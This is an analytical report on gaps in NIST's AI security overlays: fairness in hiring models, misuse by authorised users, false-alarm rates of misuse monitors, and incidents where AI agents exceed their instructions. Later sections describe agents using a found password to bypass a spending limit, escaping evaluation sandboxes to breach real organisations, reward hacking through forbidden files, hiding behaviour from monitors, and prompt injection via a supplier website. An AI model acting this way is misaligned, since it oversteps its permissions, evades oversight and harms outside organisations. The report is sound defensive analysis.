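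The exclusion is partial. Kressel and colleagues reproduce NIST's list of 12 AI risks, which includes harmful bias and confabulation (confidently producing false content). Their own table of 40 threats has a row for bias but none for confabulation. In the bias row, they describe inaccurate results and discriminatory treatment, and name unrepresentative data and accidental correlations among the causes. They recommend checking the quality and statistical properties of the data, restricting access to data and models, and monitoring the system's performance.

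The controls in the row do much less than this advice:

| Control in the bias row | What it could do about an unfair hiring model |
|---|---|
| CA-02, Control Assessments | Check whether the other controls are in place |
| CM-02, Baseline Configuration | Record which model and data the company used |
| PL-02, System Security and Privacy Plans | Document the chosen controls |
| PL-04, Rules of Behavior | Tell recruiters how they may use the system |
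| SA-10, Developer Configuration Management | Track the developer's changes to the model |
| SR-04, Provenance | Show where the training data came from |

SR-04 could be quite useful. For example, it might show that all the training data came from one office that had hired few women. But none of the six controls specifically requires anyone to compare results for different groups. The row also has no control for restricting access or monitoring the system, although Kressel and colleagues recommend both. The related ATLAS attack, Poison Training Data, covers only bias that someone causes on purpose.

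With an explicit exclusion, organisations at least know to look elsewhere for guidance on fairness. NIST similarly presents the AI Risk Management Framework on its project pages as the guide to trustworthiness and suggests using it alongside the overlays. But a company that read only the entry for CM-04 could easily think the overlay deals with bias.

### A hiring model with no breach

In NIST's recruitment use case, a model scans applicants' CVs, predicts who will succeed and does the first round of screening. The organisation may run the model itself or use one in the cloud. The organisation later updates the model with the results of interviews and hires.

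Suppose 100 people from group A and 100 from group B apply. The model passes 50 from group A and 30 from group B. (All the numbers in this example are invented.)

selection rate = applicants who pass ÷ applicants

group A: 50 ÷ 100 = 0.5

group B: 30 ÷ 100 = 0.3

selection ratio = 0.3 ÷ 0.5 = 0.6

Applicants from group B pass at 60% of the rate for group A, although there has been no breach.

The ratio does not show why the rates differ. Fewer applicants from group B may have a licence the job requires, or the model may have learned from years of decisions by managers who preferred group A. The company would have to examine the applications and the model to find out.

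Updating the model could make an unfair disparity last longer. The company learns how well people perform only if they pass the screening. Suppose 20 of the 70 rejected applicants from group B would have been good employees. They never reach an interview, so the company has no data on their performance to train the next version of the model. As with data poisoning, misleading data shape the next model, but here they come from the company's normal hiring process instead of an attacker.

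### The four-fifths rule

In 1978 four US federal agencies adopted the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which contain a rule of thumb for such cases. The agencies generally treat a group's selection rate as evidence of adverse impact if it is less than four-fifths of the highest rate for any group. In the example, four-fifths of 0.5 is 0.4, so at least 40 people from group B would have to pass, but only 30 did.

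The rule is a screening test and does not settle whether an employer has broken the law. With small numbers, a low ratio may be due to chance. If 5 of 10 people from one group passed and 3 of 10 from another, the ratio would also be 0.6, but changing two decisions would make the rates equal. With 100 people in each group, chance is a much less likely explanation, because a gap of 20 or more would appear about four times in 1,000 if both groups were equally likely to pass. The guidelines allow for small samples. Under them, a ratio above four-fifths can still be evidence of adverse impact if the difference is significant.

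The underlying law, Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, prohibits some practices that disadvantage a group even if the employer did not intend to. Lawyers call this disparate impact. An employer can defend such a practice by showing that it is related to the job and consistent with business necessity. The applicants can still win if they show that the employer refused to adopt a suitable alternative with less discriminatory results.

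Federal enforcement has weakened since April 2025, when Executive Order 14281 directed agencies to give disparate-impact cases low priority. An executive order cannot repeal Title VII, so applicants can still sue, and state or local laws may apply. The guidelines were still in the federal regulations at the end of 2025. The agencies can withdraw them without an act of Congress, so an employer has to check whether they remain in force. A ratio of 0.6 is a good reason to investigate a hiring model even if the guidelines are withdrawn.

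### What the eleven entries would do about the disparity

If the recruiting company implemented all eleven sample entries as NIST has drafted them, it would have two that could plausibly detect the disparity.

| Entry | Effect on the disparity | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| AC-06, Least Privilege | Misses it | Nobody has exceeded their access |
| CM-02, Baseline Configuration | Misses it, but helps to trace the cause | The records show which model and data pipeline the company used |
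| CM-04, Impact Analyses | Could detect it | Staff might compare the groups before making a change |
| RA-05, Vulnerability Monitoring and Scanning | Misses it | Scanners look for weaknesses in software |
| SA-11(02), Threat Modeling and Vulnerability Analyses | Probably misses it | Developers would have to count unrepresentative data as a vulnerability |
| SA-15(01), Quality Metrics | Could detect it and keep the model out of use | The company might choose a metric that compares the groups |
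| SA-15(08), Reuse of Threat and Vulnerability Information | Might reduce it | Lessons from earlier systems could include bias |
| SC-05(03), Detection and Monitoring | Misses it | The system is not overloaded |
| SC-07(10), Prevent Exfiltration | Misses it | No information has leaked |
| SI-03(08), Detect Unauthorized Commands | Misses it | The applications contain no commands |
| SI-04(02), Automated Tools for Real-Time Analysis | Probably misses it | Each decision looks normal, and the disparity appears only in the totals |

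CM-04 would help only if a change caused the disparity or if staff happened to find it while analysing a change. Regular updates would give staff chances to find it, if the company treats each update as a change. Under CM-3, the company decides which kinds of change need review.

SA-15(01) is the more promising of the two because it applies before the model goes into use. It requires the developer to define quality metrics and provide evidence of meeting them. In the added discussion, NIST suggests metrics for trust and reliability but describes them as benchmarks for resisting known attacks. The company can choose other metrics, so whether the control covers harms without an attacker depends on which ones it chooses.

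Suppose experienced recruiters review the 200 applications and find 50 suitable people in each group. The developer then tests the model on the same applications.

| | Group A | Group B | Both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| Suitable applicants | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| Applicants who pass | 50 | 30 | 80 |
| Suitable applicants who pass | 45 | 28 | 73 |
| Correct decisions | 90 | 76 | 166 |

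The model makes the right decision for 166 of 200 people, or 83%, so it meets the company's metric if that metric is at least 80% correct decisions overall. An assessor can confirm that the metric exists and that the developer has supplied the evidence, and can properly pass the control. But the model passes 90% of suitable people from group A and 56% of those from group B. If the metric had also required a selection ratio of at least 0.8, the same test would have kept the model out of use.

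A control's effectiveness depends on the organisation's requirements, so an assessor could object to the 56% only if it broke one of them. NIST's definition of a requirement covers laws, business needs and the needs of people a system affects. That is broad enough to include a requirement that the 56% breaks, but someone at the company still has to write it down.

NIST could require each organisation to set an acceptable error rate, compare error rates between groups and record its reasons, without choosing a single rate for everyone. Security controls already leave some numbers open. AC-7, for instance, lets each organisation choose how many failed logins to allow. NIST has good reason to leave the error rate open too, because an acceptable rate depends on the job, the harm from a mistake and the law, whereas a login limit that suits one office will usually suit another.

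Some security and privacy controls could even make the disparity harder to find. To test a hiring model from outside, a researcher might send pairs of applications that are identical except for the name. Monitoring under SI-04(02), which looks for people trying to extract information about a model, could flag these applications as an attack. NIST may also add SI-12(02), which limits the use of personal information in testing and training. A company that deletes its records of which group applicants belong to cannot calculate a selection ratio, although the model may still infer the group from details such as the name of a women's college. An overlay that covered bias would have to explain how to keep group data for testing and protect it from other uses.

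### What an overlay could add

An overlay for hiring systems could address the disparity mostly through controls already in SP 800-53. The middle column below is an illustration.

| Control | What an overlay could require | What NIST has drafted |
|---|---|---|
| SA-15(01), Quality Metrics | Compare pass rates and errors between groups before deployment, against limits set in advance | Metrics as benchmarks for resisting attacks |
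| CM-04, Impact Analyses | Repeat the comparison before every update | Advice to analyse the model's behaviour, with bias as one possible effect |
| CA-07, Continuous Monitoring | Calculate the ratio every month, even if nothing has changed | A place on the list of possible additions |
| SI-17, Fail-Safe Procedures | Send all rejections to a recruiter if the ratio falls below 0.8 | A place on the list of possible additions |
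| SI-18, Personally Identifiable Information Quality Operations | Check a sample of applications for errors in how the software read them | A place on the list of possible additions |

There are reasons to keep such requirements out of a security overlay. Under CM-4, people with security or privacy responsibilities carry out impact analyses, and they may know little about employment law or how to judge applicants. Managers might also assume that a security team that checked one ratio each month had dealt with discrimination as a whole.

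But the company already has staff who review changes and an official who decides whether the system may operate. If the fairness test belongs to a separate process, that official may approve the system without seeing the result. Including the test in the overlay would show the result to someone who can stop the system. The company could have employment specialists design and interpret the test, just as it relies on security specialists for penetration tests.

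Overlays can therefore cover harms without an attacker. NIST would not need a new catalogue, and for the hiring model it might not need a new control. It would need to start from harmful decisions as well as attacks, and to require the comparison between groups. Its published draft does neither. A company could implement all eleven entries, pass an assessment of each one, and still reject suitable applicants from group B far more often than those from group A.

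## Misuse by people who are allowed to use the system

In the hiring example, the recruiters used their model as intended, and its results were unfair to applicants. In misuse, the harm comes from what someone does with the model, even if the model works perfectly.

Access control does little to prevent misuse by authorised users, even if the organisation strictly applies AC-06, the control for least privilege. Suppose a company sells a speech generator to the public. A customer who records audiobooks needs to upload a voice sample and generate speech, and so does a fraudster who wants to imitate someone's daughter on the phone. Both have valid accounts with the same minimal permissions, and the company can't tell their purposes apart by checking their passwords.

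The parent who gets the call is also outside the system, with no account and no record in the company's logs. Like the unfair rejections in the hiring example, the parent's loss does not affect the system's impact level. The company may learn of the fraud only if the parent or the police complain.

### Three kinds of misuse

| Kind of misuse | Example | Does the user intend harm? |
|---|---|---|
| Defeating a safeguard | A fraudster tricks the generator into imitating a real person, despite a built-in rule against it | Usually |
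| Doing harm without defeating a safeguard | A fraudster imitates a real person with a generator that has no such rule | Yes |
| Relying on a system beyond its purpose | A factory supervisor sees that the model predicts no pump failure and lets a worker open a running pump | No |

Misuse resembles an attack on the system only when the user defeats a safeguard. Engineers can then look for attempts and repair the weakness. If a generator has no rule against imitation, a fraudster can make an ordinary request and get an ordinary result. The company's terms of service may forbid fraud, but a customer can break them without leaving any technical sign.

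The supervisor has misunderstood what the model is for. It predicts when pumps will need repair, not whether a pump is safe to open. Under an existing control, PL-04 (Rules of Behavior), the factory could tell staff to use the predictions only for planning repairs. NIST also lists SC-43 (Usage Restrictions) among the controls it may add to its predictive AI overlay. Such rules have a good chance of working on the supervisor, who means no harm and will probably follow clear instructions, but a fraudster will ignore them.

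### Misuse in the attack taxonomy

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the taxonomy on which NIST bases its overlays, gives misuse its own class, NISTAML.04. The only entry in the class is prompt injection, with the system's main user as the attacker. In a presentation on the taxonomy, Vassilev defines misuse as deliberately circumventing technical restrictions that the owner of a generative AI system has placed on its use.

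Under this definition, customers who use a company's generator for imitation aren't misusing it if the company has no rule against imitation. An overlay based on the taxonomy could therefore help an organisation defend its existing safeguards, but would give it little reason to add new ones.

Two of the mitigations that Vassilev and colleagues describe can also work on people who simply ask for something harmful. One is training models to make harmful capabilities harder to reach, and the other is using separate software to detect harmful requests and end the conversation.

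The attack codes may cause further confusion because prompt injection has the same code, NISTAML.018, whether the attacker wants to disrupt a service, corrupt its results, extract private information or misuse the model. An overlay entry that listed only that code would not show whom the control protects. The control might keep a hostile user out of the company's database without protecting the parent on the phone.

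Predictive AI has no misuse class at all, so none of NIST's eleven sample entries has a misuse code.

### NIST's guidelines on misuse risk

NIST's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (AI 800-1, 2025) focuses on harm to the public. Dual-use foundation models are large, general-purpose models that could seriously endanger public safety, for example by helping non-experts make weapons or by automating cyberattacks. The guidelines are voluntary and mainly for the companies that develop these models.

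NIST separates unauthorised access, such as breaking in to steal a model, from unauthorised use, where someone with a valid account defeats a safeguard or breaks the terms of service. The guidelines therefore cover deliberate misuse whether or not the user defeats a safeguard. They exclude accidental harm, so they do not cover the supervisor. They also exclude smaller, specialised models, which probably rules out the speech generator, although NIST acknowledges that people can misuse such models too.

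AI 800-1 is still a draft, according to NIST's COSAiS status page, last updated on 20 October 2026. NIST published a first version in July 2024 and a second in January 2025, and took comments on the second until 15 March 2025. According to NIST's *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, the revision drew on comments from more than 70 experts and added long appendices on measuring misuse risk, on chemical and biological misuse, and on cyber misuse.

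The second draft has seven objectives and 20 practices. The last column below is an illustration, because NIST has not published its own matches.

| Objective | Practices | Closest SP 800-53 controls |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Identify potential misuse risk | Forecast the model's capabilities, describe who might misuse them and how, and estimate the risk | None for forecasting capabilities |
| 2. Plan to manage the risk | Match safeguards to expected capabilities, and plan the time and staff needed | General planning controls, in part |
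| 3. Protect the model from unauthorised access | Assess the risk of theft and secure the model | AC-06, SC-07(10), SC-28 |
| 4. Measure the risk | Test for dangerous capabilities, and have red teams try to get past safeguards | None for capability tests; CA-08 for red teams |
| 5. Mitigate the risk before deployment | Add safeguards, reassess the risk, and limit or delay release if necessary | SI-15 for filtering output; none for the release decision |
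| 6. Monitor and respond | Watch for misuse, respond to it, accept reports, protect good-faith researchers and pay them for finding flaws | AU-02, AU-06, SI-04 and the Incident Response family |
| 7. Disclose practices | Publish reports, share methods and report incidents | Incident reporting, in part |

Under the first objective, a developer writes threat profiles before training the model. Each profile identifies who might misuse the model, the chain of tasks they would have to complete, the tasks the model could help with, and the resulting harm. For example, a criminal who wants to hold a hospital's records to ransom must find a weakness, obtain a harmful program, get into the network and collect the money. If the criminal can easily buy the program, a model that can write it adds little risk. NIST calls this added risk the model's marginal risk, and asks developers to assess it instead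 of the total risk from ransom attacks.

### Matching the practices to SP 800-53

NIST's use-case page lists the mapping planned for its developer overlay as "resources pending". It is unclear how NIST will treat practices with no matching control.

Protecting the model from theft is the easiest task to match to controls in SP 800-53, and NIST refers developers to that catalogue for help in judging how likely a theft is. AC-06 limits who can reach the model weights, SC-28 protects them in storage, and SC-07(10) helps to stop anyone sending them out of the network. These controls also reduce misuse, because someone who has stolen the weights can run the model without the company's monitoring.

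Logging and monitoring controls also fit this kind of misuse fairly well. AU-02 covers which events a system logs. Under AU-06, an organisation defines inappropriate or unusual activity and reviews its logs for it. NIST could write specific kinds of misuse into that definition, such as repeated attempts to imitate people without their consent. But a log of chatbot requests can contain very private conversations, so the organisation would have to limit who reads it and protect it from theft.

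Output filtering (SI-15) is a weaker match. It is designed to catch unexpected output, but a convincing copy of a voice is the expected output of a speech generator. The overlay would need to instruct developers to check output for harm as well.

CA-08, Penetration Testing, would need a different goal. A red team that tests for misuse succeeds when it gets a harmful result, even if it never breaks into anything. NIST recommends giving the team at least as much information as a real attacker would have, and making its task easier if it has less time or expertise than the attacker.

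Incident response also needs adapting, since restoring a company's servers doesn't help a fraud victim. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that NIST plans to update SP 800-61, its main guide to incident response. Part A would cover cybersecurity incidents involving AI, and NIST is considering a Part B for misuse, malfunction and other unintended actions.

Three important practices have no near equivalent.

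To forecast a planned model's dangerous capabilities, a developer looks at similar models already in use, how people have misused them and how well their safeguards have worked. It then estimates what the planned model will be able to do and how uncertain that estimate is. The risk assessment controls in SP 800-53 mainly concern threats to a system and its information, so a developer could follow them closely without asking what its model might help customers do to other people.

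Tests for dangerous capabilities measure whether a model is too good at harmful tasks, whereas developers usually test whether a system does its job well enough. NIST suggests starting with cheap automated tests and moving to more precise ones if the results are unclear or worrying. Testers should try hard to get the model's best performance, because a low score after little effort could give false reassurance. A model may also seem dangerous in a simple test but turn out to be of little use for causing harm under realistic conditions.

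Authorisation is the closest existing step to deciding whether to release a model. The authorising official would need forecasts and test results that the security controls don't supply. The official can also shut down a running system, but nobody can reliably recall model weights that the public has downloaded. Anyone can then run the model without an account, a log or a monitor, so for openly released models the release decision matters more than the monitoring controls.

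If NIST begins its mapping with the controls, it could easily leave out these three practices without anyone noticing. A better mapping would list all 20 practices and show which have no control, so that NIST could write new controls for them.

### Why most alerts would be false

A good match on paper can still work badly, and monitoring is the clearest case because harmful requests are rare. Suppose 1 request in 100,000 to a chatbot is harmful. A monitor catches 99% of the harmful requests and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones. All these numbers are invented. On a day with 10 million requests, the results would be:

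| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests | 100 | 9,999,900 | 10,000,000 |
| Flagged | 99 | 99,999 | 100,098 |
| Not flagged | 1 | 9,899,901 | 9,899,902 |

share of alerts that are real = 99 ÷ 100,098 ≈ 0.001

Only about 1 alert in 1,000 flags a harmful request. If each alert took five minutes to review, the company would need more than 1,000 reviewers working eight hours a day to find 99 harmful requests.

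The company needs fewer false alerts. Catching every harmful request would add only one real alert to the 100,098. If the monitor wrongly flagged 0.01% of harmless requests instead of 1%, there would be about 1,000 false alerts and 1 alert in 11 would be real. For half of the alerts to be real, the monitor could wrongly flag only about 1 harmless request in 100,000.

Intrusion detection has the same problem, since most activity on a network is harmless. But an analyst investigating a possible break-in can often find independent evidence, such as an altered file or a login from an unfamiliar place. An analyst investigating possible misuse may have the whole conversation and still not know what the user wants. A question about how a software flaw works could come from an engineer who has to repair it or from someone planning to exploit it.

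Intrusion monitoring therefore needs another way to sort alerts when it is used to detect misuse. NIST suggests tiered detection, in which lightweight automated tools scan the traffic and people check what they find. A second automated check could filter the alerts before people see them. If it kept 90 of the 99 real alerts and dismissed 99% of the false ones, about 1,090 alerts would remain, 1 in 12 of them real, and a dozen people could review them. This estimate holds only if the second check does not make the same mistakes as the first, which is doubtful if both use similar models. Vassilev and colleagues also warn that a detection system may fail in the same cases as the model it monitors.

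The company could also count alerts for each account. A harmless customer who sends 1,000 requests would trigger about 10 false alerts. A customer with 50 harmful requests among 1,000 would trigger about 59 alerts and stand out. However, a security engineer who asks about software flaws all day might trigger just as many. A state that ran its cyberattacks through several accounts, as in the example from Raunak and Cihon, would also spread the alerts across those accounts.

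The accuracy a monitor needs depends on what happens after an alert. If the chatbot only declines to answer, the 99,999 false alerts are a nuisance, and a company might accept them to prevent a very serious harm. But the company could not reasonably close that many accounts or report their owners to the police.

An assessor who checks SI-04 in the usual way could conclude that the control is in place because the monitor runs and its alerts reach a reviewer, even if the reviewer has time to read only one alert in 100. NIST recommends testing misuse detection regularly, including with red teams. Red teams can show how much misuse the monitor misses, but the company also has to run it on ordinary requests to see how many it wrongly flags. An overlay could call for both figures and for the number of alerts that staff can review in a day.

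### Are permitted users a kind of insider?

Security specialists could fairly reply that they have dealt with misuse by permitted users for decades. An employee who sells customer records has a valid account and a harmful purpose, like the fraudster. SP 800-53 has controls for this, including background checks, separation of duties, logging and an insider threat programme.

The reply is convincing about misuse by a developer's own staff. NIST recommends restricting which employees can reach the most dangerous models, recording what they do, requiring two people to act together, and keeping the model's other safeguards on when employees use it. These are ordinary insider controls, and they apply to AI with little change. But an organisation has to choose to add many of them, because the SP 800-53 baselines do not address insider threats.

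They also work reasonably well when an organisation gives an AI tool to its employees, because the organisation knows who those employees are and what their jobs involve. If someone in payroll asks a chatbot to write convincing emails from a bank, a manager can ask why and, if necessary, withdraw access.

Customers of a public service differ from insiders because the company has not interviewed them and does not know their jobs, so it has little idea what would be unusual for each of them. It can't have a second person approve every request, and a customer who loses one account may open another. Insider controls also mainly protect the organisation's own information and systems, which the fraudster has no need to take or damage.

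A company can make some customers more like insiders by checking who they are. NIST suggests limiting the riskiest features to users who are less likely to misuse them and to settings that are easier to monitor. A developer might let anyone ask general questions about computer security but require proof of identity and employment for tools that search for software flaws. Misuse by these vetted customers would probably be rarer and easier to trace. However, the requirement would exclude people who have good reasons to use the tools but no employer to vouch for them, such as students and independent researchers. Vetted customers can still have harmful purposes, so the company would have to keep monitoring them too.

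## AI agents that exceed their instructions

An AI agent can do damage that nobody intended, unlike a fraudster with a valid account, who means to do harm. In the earlier example, the factory's maintenance agent cancelled one purchase order and placed another to avoid a delay. Its operator had asked it only to schedule maintenance, and no attacker had interfered.

This also differs from an ordinary malfunction. The pump model fails at its task when it misses a failure, but the maintenance agent may have kept every repair on time by means its operator had not permitted. An engineer who measured only on-time repairs would record a success.

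Between July and October 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta disclosed roughly 30 cases of agents taking unauthorised actions during the companies' own training or evaluation, according to TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an opinion article by a security executive. On 16 October, three US agencies published guidance on such events.

### What counts as a control incident

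In 2026, NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*, which contains ten voluntary practices for preventing and handling these events. The practices are mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with little human supervision, though they may also suit organisations that use such agents. CISA particularly has in mind unreleased agents with reduced safeguards, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*.

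The agencies call the event an "SI control incident" (SI is the government's new name for AI). The table applies each part of their definition to the maintenance agent.

| Part of the definition | The maintenance agent |
|---|---|
| One or more agents take significant actions | It changed two orders, and whether that is "significant" may depend on the sums |
| The actions are uninstructed, meaning that neither the operator nor an adversarial source directed them | The engineer asked for a schedule, and nobody else gave the agent instructions |
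| They compromise a policy, control or security measure, explicit or implicit | The factory had no written rule that only buyers may change orders, but everyone assumed it |
| The operator imposed that measure to set the scope of the task or to ensure human oversight | A buyer normally sees each order and can refuse it |

The changed orders would therefore probably count as a control incident. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, whose main author belongs to a task force of NIST's AI consortium, gives the agencies' examples of control incidents outside computer security, including unauthorised payments, unauthorised messages to outsiders, and exploiting a weakness caused by human error. The engineer's mistake in giving the agent access to purchasing would not exclude the event.

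The word "implicit" is necessary because no operator can list everything an agent should not do. But it also allows an operator to claim after an incident that a rule existed all along, and an outsider cannot check that claim. The agencies reduce this problem by advising operators to define each agent's security boundary and scope of action.

The definition does not require harm. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, a RAND report by Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025), uses "loss of control" for much graver situations, in which human oversight fails to constrain a general-purpose AI and the consequences could be catastrophic. The agencies' lower threshold lets organisations learn from small events. The agencies also define a near-miss as an event that did not become an incident but carried a foreseeable or imminent risk of one. If the purchasing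 system had rejected the agent's changes, the factory could have recorded a near-miss.

A control incident is one in which the AI system is the source of the problem, whereas a cybersecurity incident, as federal law defines it, is one in which a system or its information is the target. One event can be both. If the maintenance agent broke into a supplier's computers to look for spare parts, the factory would have a control incident and the supplier would have a cybersecurity incident. "Control incident" is narrower than the category of "misuse or malfunction" that Raunak and Cihon proposed, because it leaves out users who intend harm and models that only give wrong answers.

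### When an attacker is part of the cause

The agencies treat an action as instructed if it results from prompt injection or from a backdoor that someone planted in the model. This works well when the agent does exactly what the attacker wanted, but less well when the agent goes further than the attacker intended.

Suppose the maintenance agent has to get pump seals by Friday. A dishonest supplier has hidden instructions on its website for AI agents to order from it at double the usual price. The agent follows them, but the purchasing system rejects the order because it exceeds the agent's spending limit. The agent then finds a manager's password in a shared folder and uses it to approve the order.

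| Action | Who directed it | Control incident? |
|---|---|---|
| Looking for seals | The operator | No |
| Ordering at double the price | The supplier, through the hidden text | No |
| Using the manager's password | Nobody | Yes, if each action counts separately |

The agencies define "uninstructed" by the action, so judging each action separately seems right. But National Law Review describes actions "produced by a prompt injection" as instructed, and without the hidden text the agent would have had no oversized order to approve, so someone could reasonably classify the whole episode as a cybersecurity incident.

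Separate judgements are more useful to the factory because it has two faults to repair. The agent follows instructions it finds on web pages, and it uses other people's passwords when a limit blocks it. If staff record both faults as prompt injection, they may never investigate the agent's use of the password.

Engineers could test whether the two faults are connected by giving copies of the agent, in a closed test system, an honest order that also exceeds the limit. Suppose the copies use the password in 36 of 100 runs, compared with 40 of 100 when the hidden text is present. The difference could easily be chance, so the agent probably tends to do this whenever a limit blocks its task. If the copies used the password in only 2 of the 100 honest runs, the hidden text would look like a major cause. One run of each kind would prove little, because AI systems can respond differently under similar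 conditions. Participants in NIST's May workshop said this variation makes incidents hard to reproduce, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*.

Such tests take time, and responders have to act before they know the cause. Lebanon24's *تحذير أميركي.. ماذا لو خرج الذكاء الاصطناعي عن السيطرة؟* summarises the view of an expert at BeyondTrust, which sells identity security products. The expert finds the agencies' distinction hard to apply. During an incident, investigators usually don't know an agent's intent, but they do have its identity, its permissions and a log of its actions. BeyondTrust has a commercial reason to emphasise identity, but the point holds for the factory. Staff should stop the agent, change the manager's password and cancel the order before they discuss how to classify the event.

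### Familiar practices and new ones

The agencies build on the NIST Cybersecurity Framework and SP 800-61, NIST's guide to incident response, so much of their advice is familiar. The matches to SP 800-53 controls in the table below are illustrative.

| Practice | Familiar part | Newer part |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Technical controls | Least privilege (AC-6), network allowlists (SC-7(5)), single-use machines (SI-14) | Restricting an agent's ways of copying model weights or running a model unmonitored |
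| 2. Readiness of staff and organisation | Drills (IR-3), risk assessment (RA-3), outside auditors (CA-2(1)) | Approval by senior leaders before training or evaluation starts |
| 3. Monitoring | System monitoring (SI-4), decoys (SC-26) | Monitoring the agent's reasoning as well as its actions |
| 4. Securing the monitors | Protecting logs (AU-9), testing monitoring tools (SI-4(9)) | Treating the agent's output as a possible attack on the monitor |
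| 5. Evidence | Reliable time stamps (AU-8), keeping logs (AU-11) | Keeping model weights and saved versions from training |
| 6. Shutdown | Incident handling (IR-4), revoking credentials (IA-5) | Pausing similar agents |
| 7. Recovery | Restoring a known good state (CP-10), repairing flaws (SI-2) | Recovering without teaching the model the wrong lesson |
| 8. Affected parties | Sharing incident information with other organisations (IR-4(8)) | Sharing transcripts of the agent's activity |
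| 9. Government | Incident reporting (IR-6) | Voluntary reports on control incidents and near-misses |
| 10. The public | Public relations after an incident (IR-4(15)) | Publishing details early where appropriate |

A network allowlist blocks every connection except those a system is permitted to make. The decoys include "canaries", such as a false password. Nobody has a reason to use it, so any use is a warning. A bank's security team would be familiar with nearly everything in the middle column.

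The newer parts are mostly needed because the source of the problem is an AI model. Many monitors are also AI models that read an agent's output, and text in that output might mislead them. The agencies therefore recommend testing the monitors by attacking them. They also want people to verify the key facts after an incident, and models from a different family to cross-check those facts, since a closely related model could make the same mistakes as the agent.

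The red teams that carry out these tests may include AI systems, which could exceed their instructions. According to The Vanguard USA, the agencies would allow the use of AI systems only "where out-of-scope actions could not result in harm to critical systems".

Recovery during training is the least familiar problem. Developers train an agent by scoring its behaviour and adjusting the model to favour behaviour that scores well. Suppose an agent opens a file it should not have, copies the answer and gets full marks. The developers repair the file permissions and resume from the latest saved version of the model. Training may already have strengthened that version's tendency to look for answers in files it should not open, in which case the developers would have to return to an earlier version or change the scoring.

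Penalising the behaviour in training can also teach an agent to hide it. If developers lower an agent's score whenever the monitor catches it, an agent that behaves properly scores the same as one that misbehaves undetected, so training may produce either. The agencies' advice on "training-safe recovery" is to avoid both reinforcing the behaviour and making it harder to detect.

Nothing in SP 800-53 is similar to this advice. NIST's planned overlay for AI agents could use most of the familiar measures from the catalogue unchanged, and would include many of them anyway as defences against prompt injection. Training-safe recovery doesn't defend against an attack, so anyone who looks for controls by starting from attacks would probably miss it.

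### Two incidents with different causes

In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation that should have kept them off the internet. Gallagher, Manson and Robertson report in *Anthropic, OpenAI cyber failures raise concerns over US national security* that the breach involved three models and took only hours. SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right* attributes the isolation failure to a previously unknown software flaw. Hugging Face later recovered records of roughly 17,600 actions by the agents.

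Lebanon24 also reports, citing MIT Technology Review, that the agents were looking for solutions to problems they could not solve, and that OpenAI's researchers attributed the behaviour to training that had rewarded it.

The news led Anthropic to audit 141,006 of its cybersecurity evaluations, and it found three cases in which its models had reached real organisations. TechRadar reports that the instructions described an offline simulation, but the test machines were connected to the internet because of a misunderstanding with an evaluation partner. In one case, a model stole credentials and a database of internal production data. In another, a model distributed malicious software, which outside machines then ran. The earliest breach happened in April. At least two of the organisations had noticed nothing until Anthropic told them.

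OpenAI disclosed a similar error in a test with the evaluation company Irregular. The test had a made-up target whose name happened to match a real website, and the model attacked the real site.

The Hugging Face breach fits the definition of a control incident well, because OpenAI had set a boundary and its agents crossed it without instruction. The other cases fit less well. Anthropic's models were told to attack computer systems and given false information about where those systems were. In OpenAI's test with Irregular, the model attacked a target with the name it was given. Both companies surely had an implicit rule against attacking real organisations, so the cases can still count. But if the network had matched its description, these attacks would have stayed inside the test.

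### Controls that would have helped whatever the motive

Several controls could have reduced the damage in both incidents, whether the agent was pursuing a higher score or following a mistaken instruction.

| Control | OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face | Anthropic's evaluations |
|---|---|---|
| Network isolation, with a test before each evaluation | A test might have missed the unknown flaw, but a second, separate barrier could have held | A test could have revealed the open connection |
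| An alarm on traffic to the internet | Could have shortened the attack | Could have revealed the error in April |
| Automatic shutdown | Valuable, because the breach took only hours | Valuable once an alarm had gone off |
| Least privilege in the outside organisation's systems | Could have limited what the agents reached | Could have limited the use of stolen credentials |
| Complete logs | Helped Hugging Face to reconstruct the attack | Helped Anthropic to find the old breaches |

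Isolation existed only on paper in both cases. An assessor who read the design of Anthropic's tests could have concluded that the control was in place, but could have found the mistake by checking whether a test machine could open an outside website.

The alarm would avoid much of the difficulty of monitoring for misuse, where harmful requests look like harmless ones. An offline test has no legitimate internet traffic, so a single connection is worth investigating. This matters because the events are rare. Lebanon24 reports six incidents in the same 141,006 evaluations, possibly because it counts individual runs, and even that is about one in 23,500. A false alarm would also do little harm, since stopping a test run delays a researcher but does not punish a customer.

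As a further safeguard for companies that buy evaluations, SC Media suggests that the evaluator should be able to tell, months later, whether a faulty configuration affected a particular customer's test. The evaluator would need to record which version ran, with which settings, and who approved them. These are ordinary configuration management records, and they are useful whether the fault lies in the agent or in the test.

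Other remedies depend on the cause. If training rewarded OpenAI's agents for getting answers by forbidden means, OpenAI has to change the training, but the same change would not have disconnected Anthropic's test machines. Anthropic needed accurate instructions and a correctly configured network, and it could also train its models to stop when they find signs that a target is real.

### Should an organisation treat an agent as an insider?

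Thiergart and colleagues' draft standard already treats a misaligned model as a kind of insider threat. The three agencies take a similar view, advising organisations to build controls "with the expectation that SI agents will frequently locate and exploit misconfigurations and vulnerabilities" (quoted in National Law Review).

An agent does resemble a dishonest employee in some important respects. It has a valid account, works inside the network and can keep trying when something blocks it. Suppose a gap in a system's access rules lets through one attempt in 1,000, and each attempt is independent of the others:

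chance of at least one success in n attempts = 1 − (1 − 0.001)^n

If each attempt to get past a security control has a 0.1% chance of success, an ordinary program that tries once will rarely succeed, but an agent that tries 500 times during a long task has about a 39% chance of succeeding at least once. A weakness that engineers could safely ignore in ordinary software may therefore be serious when an agent is used.

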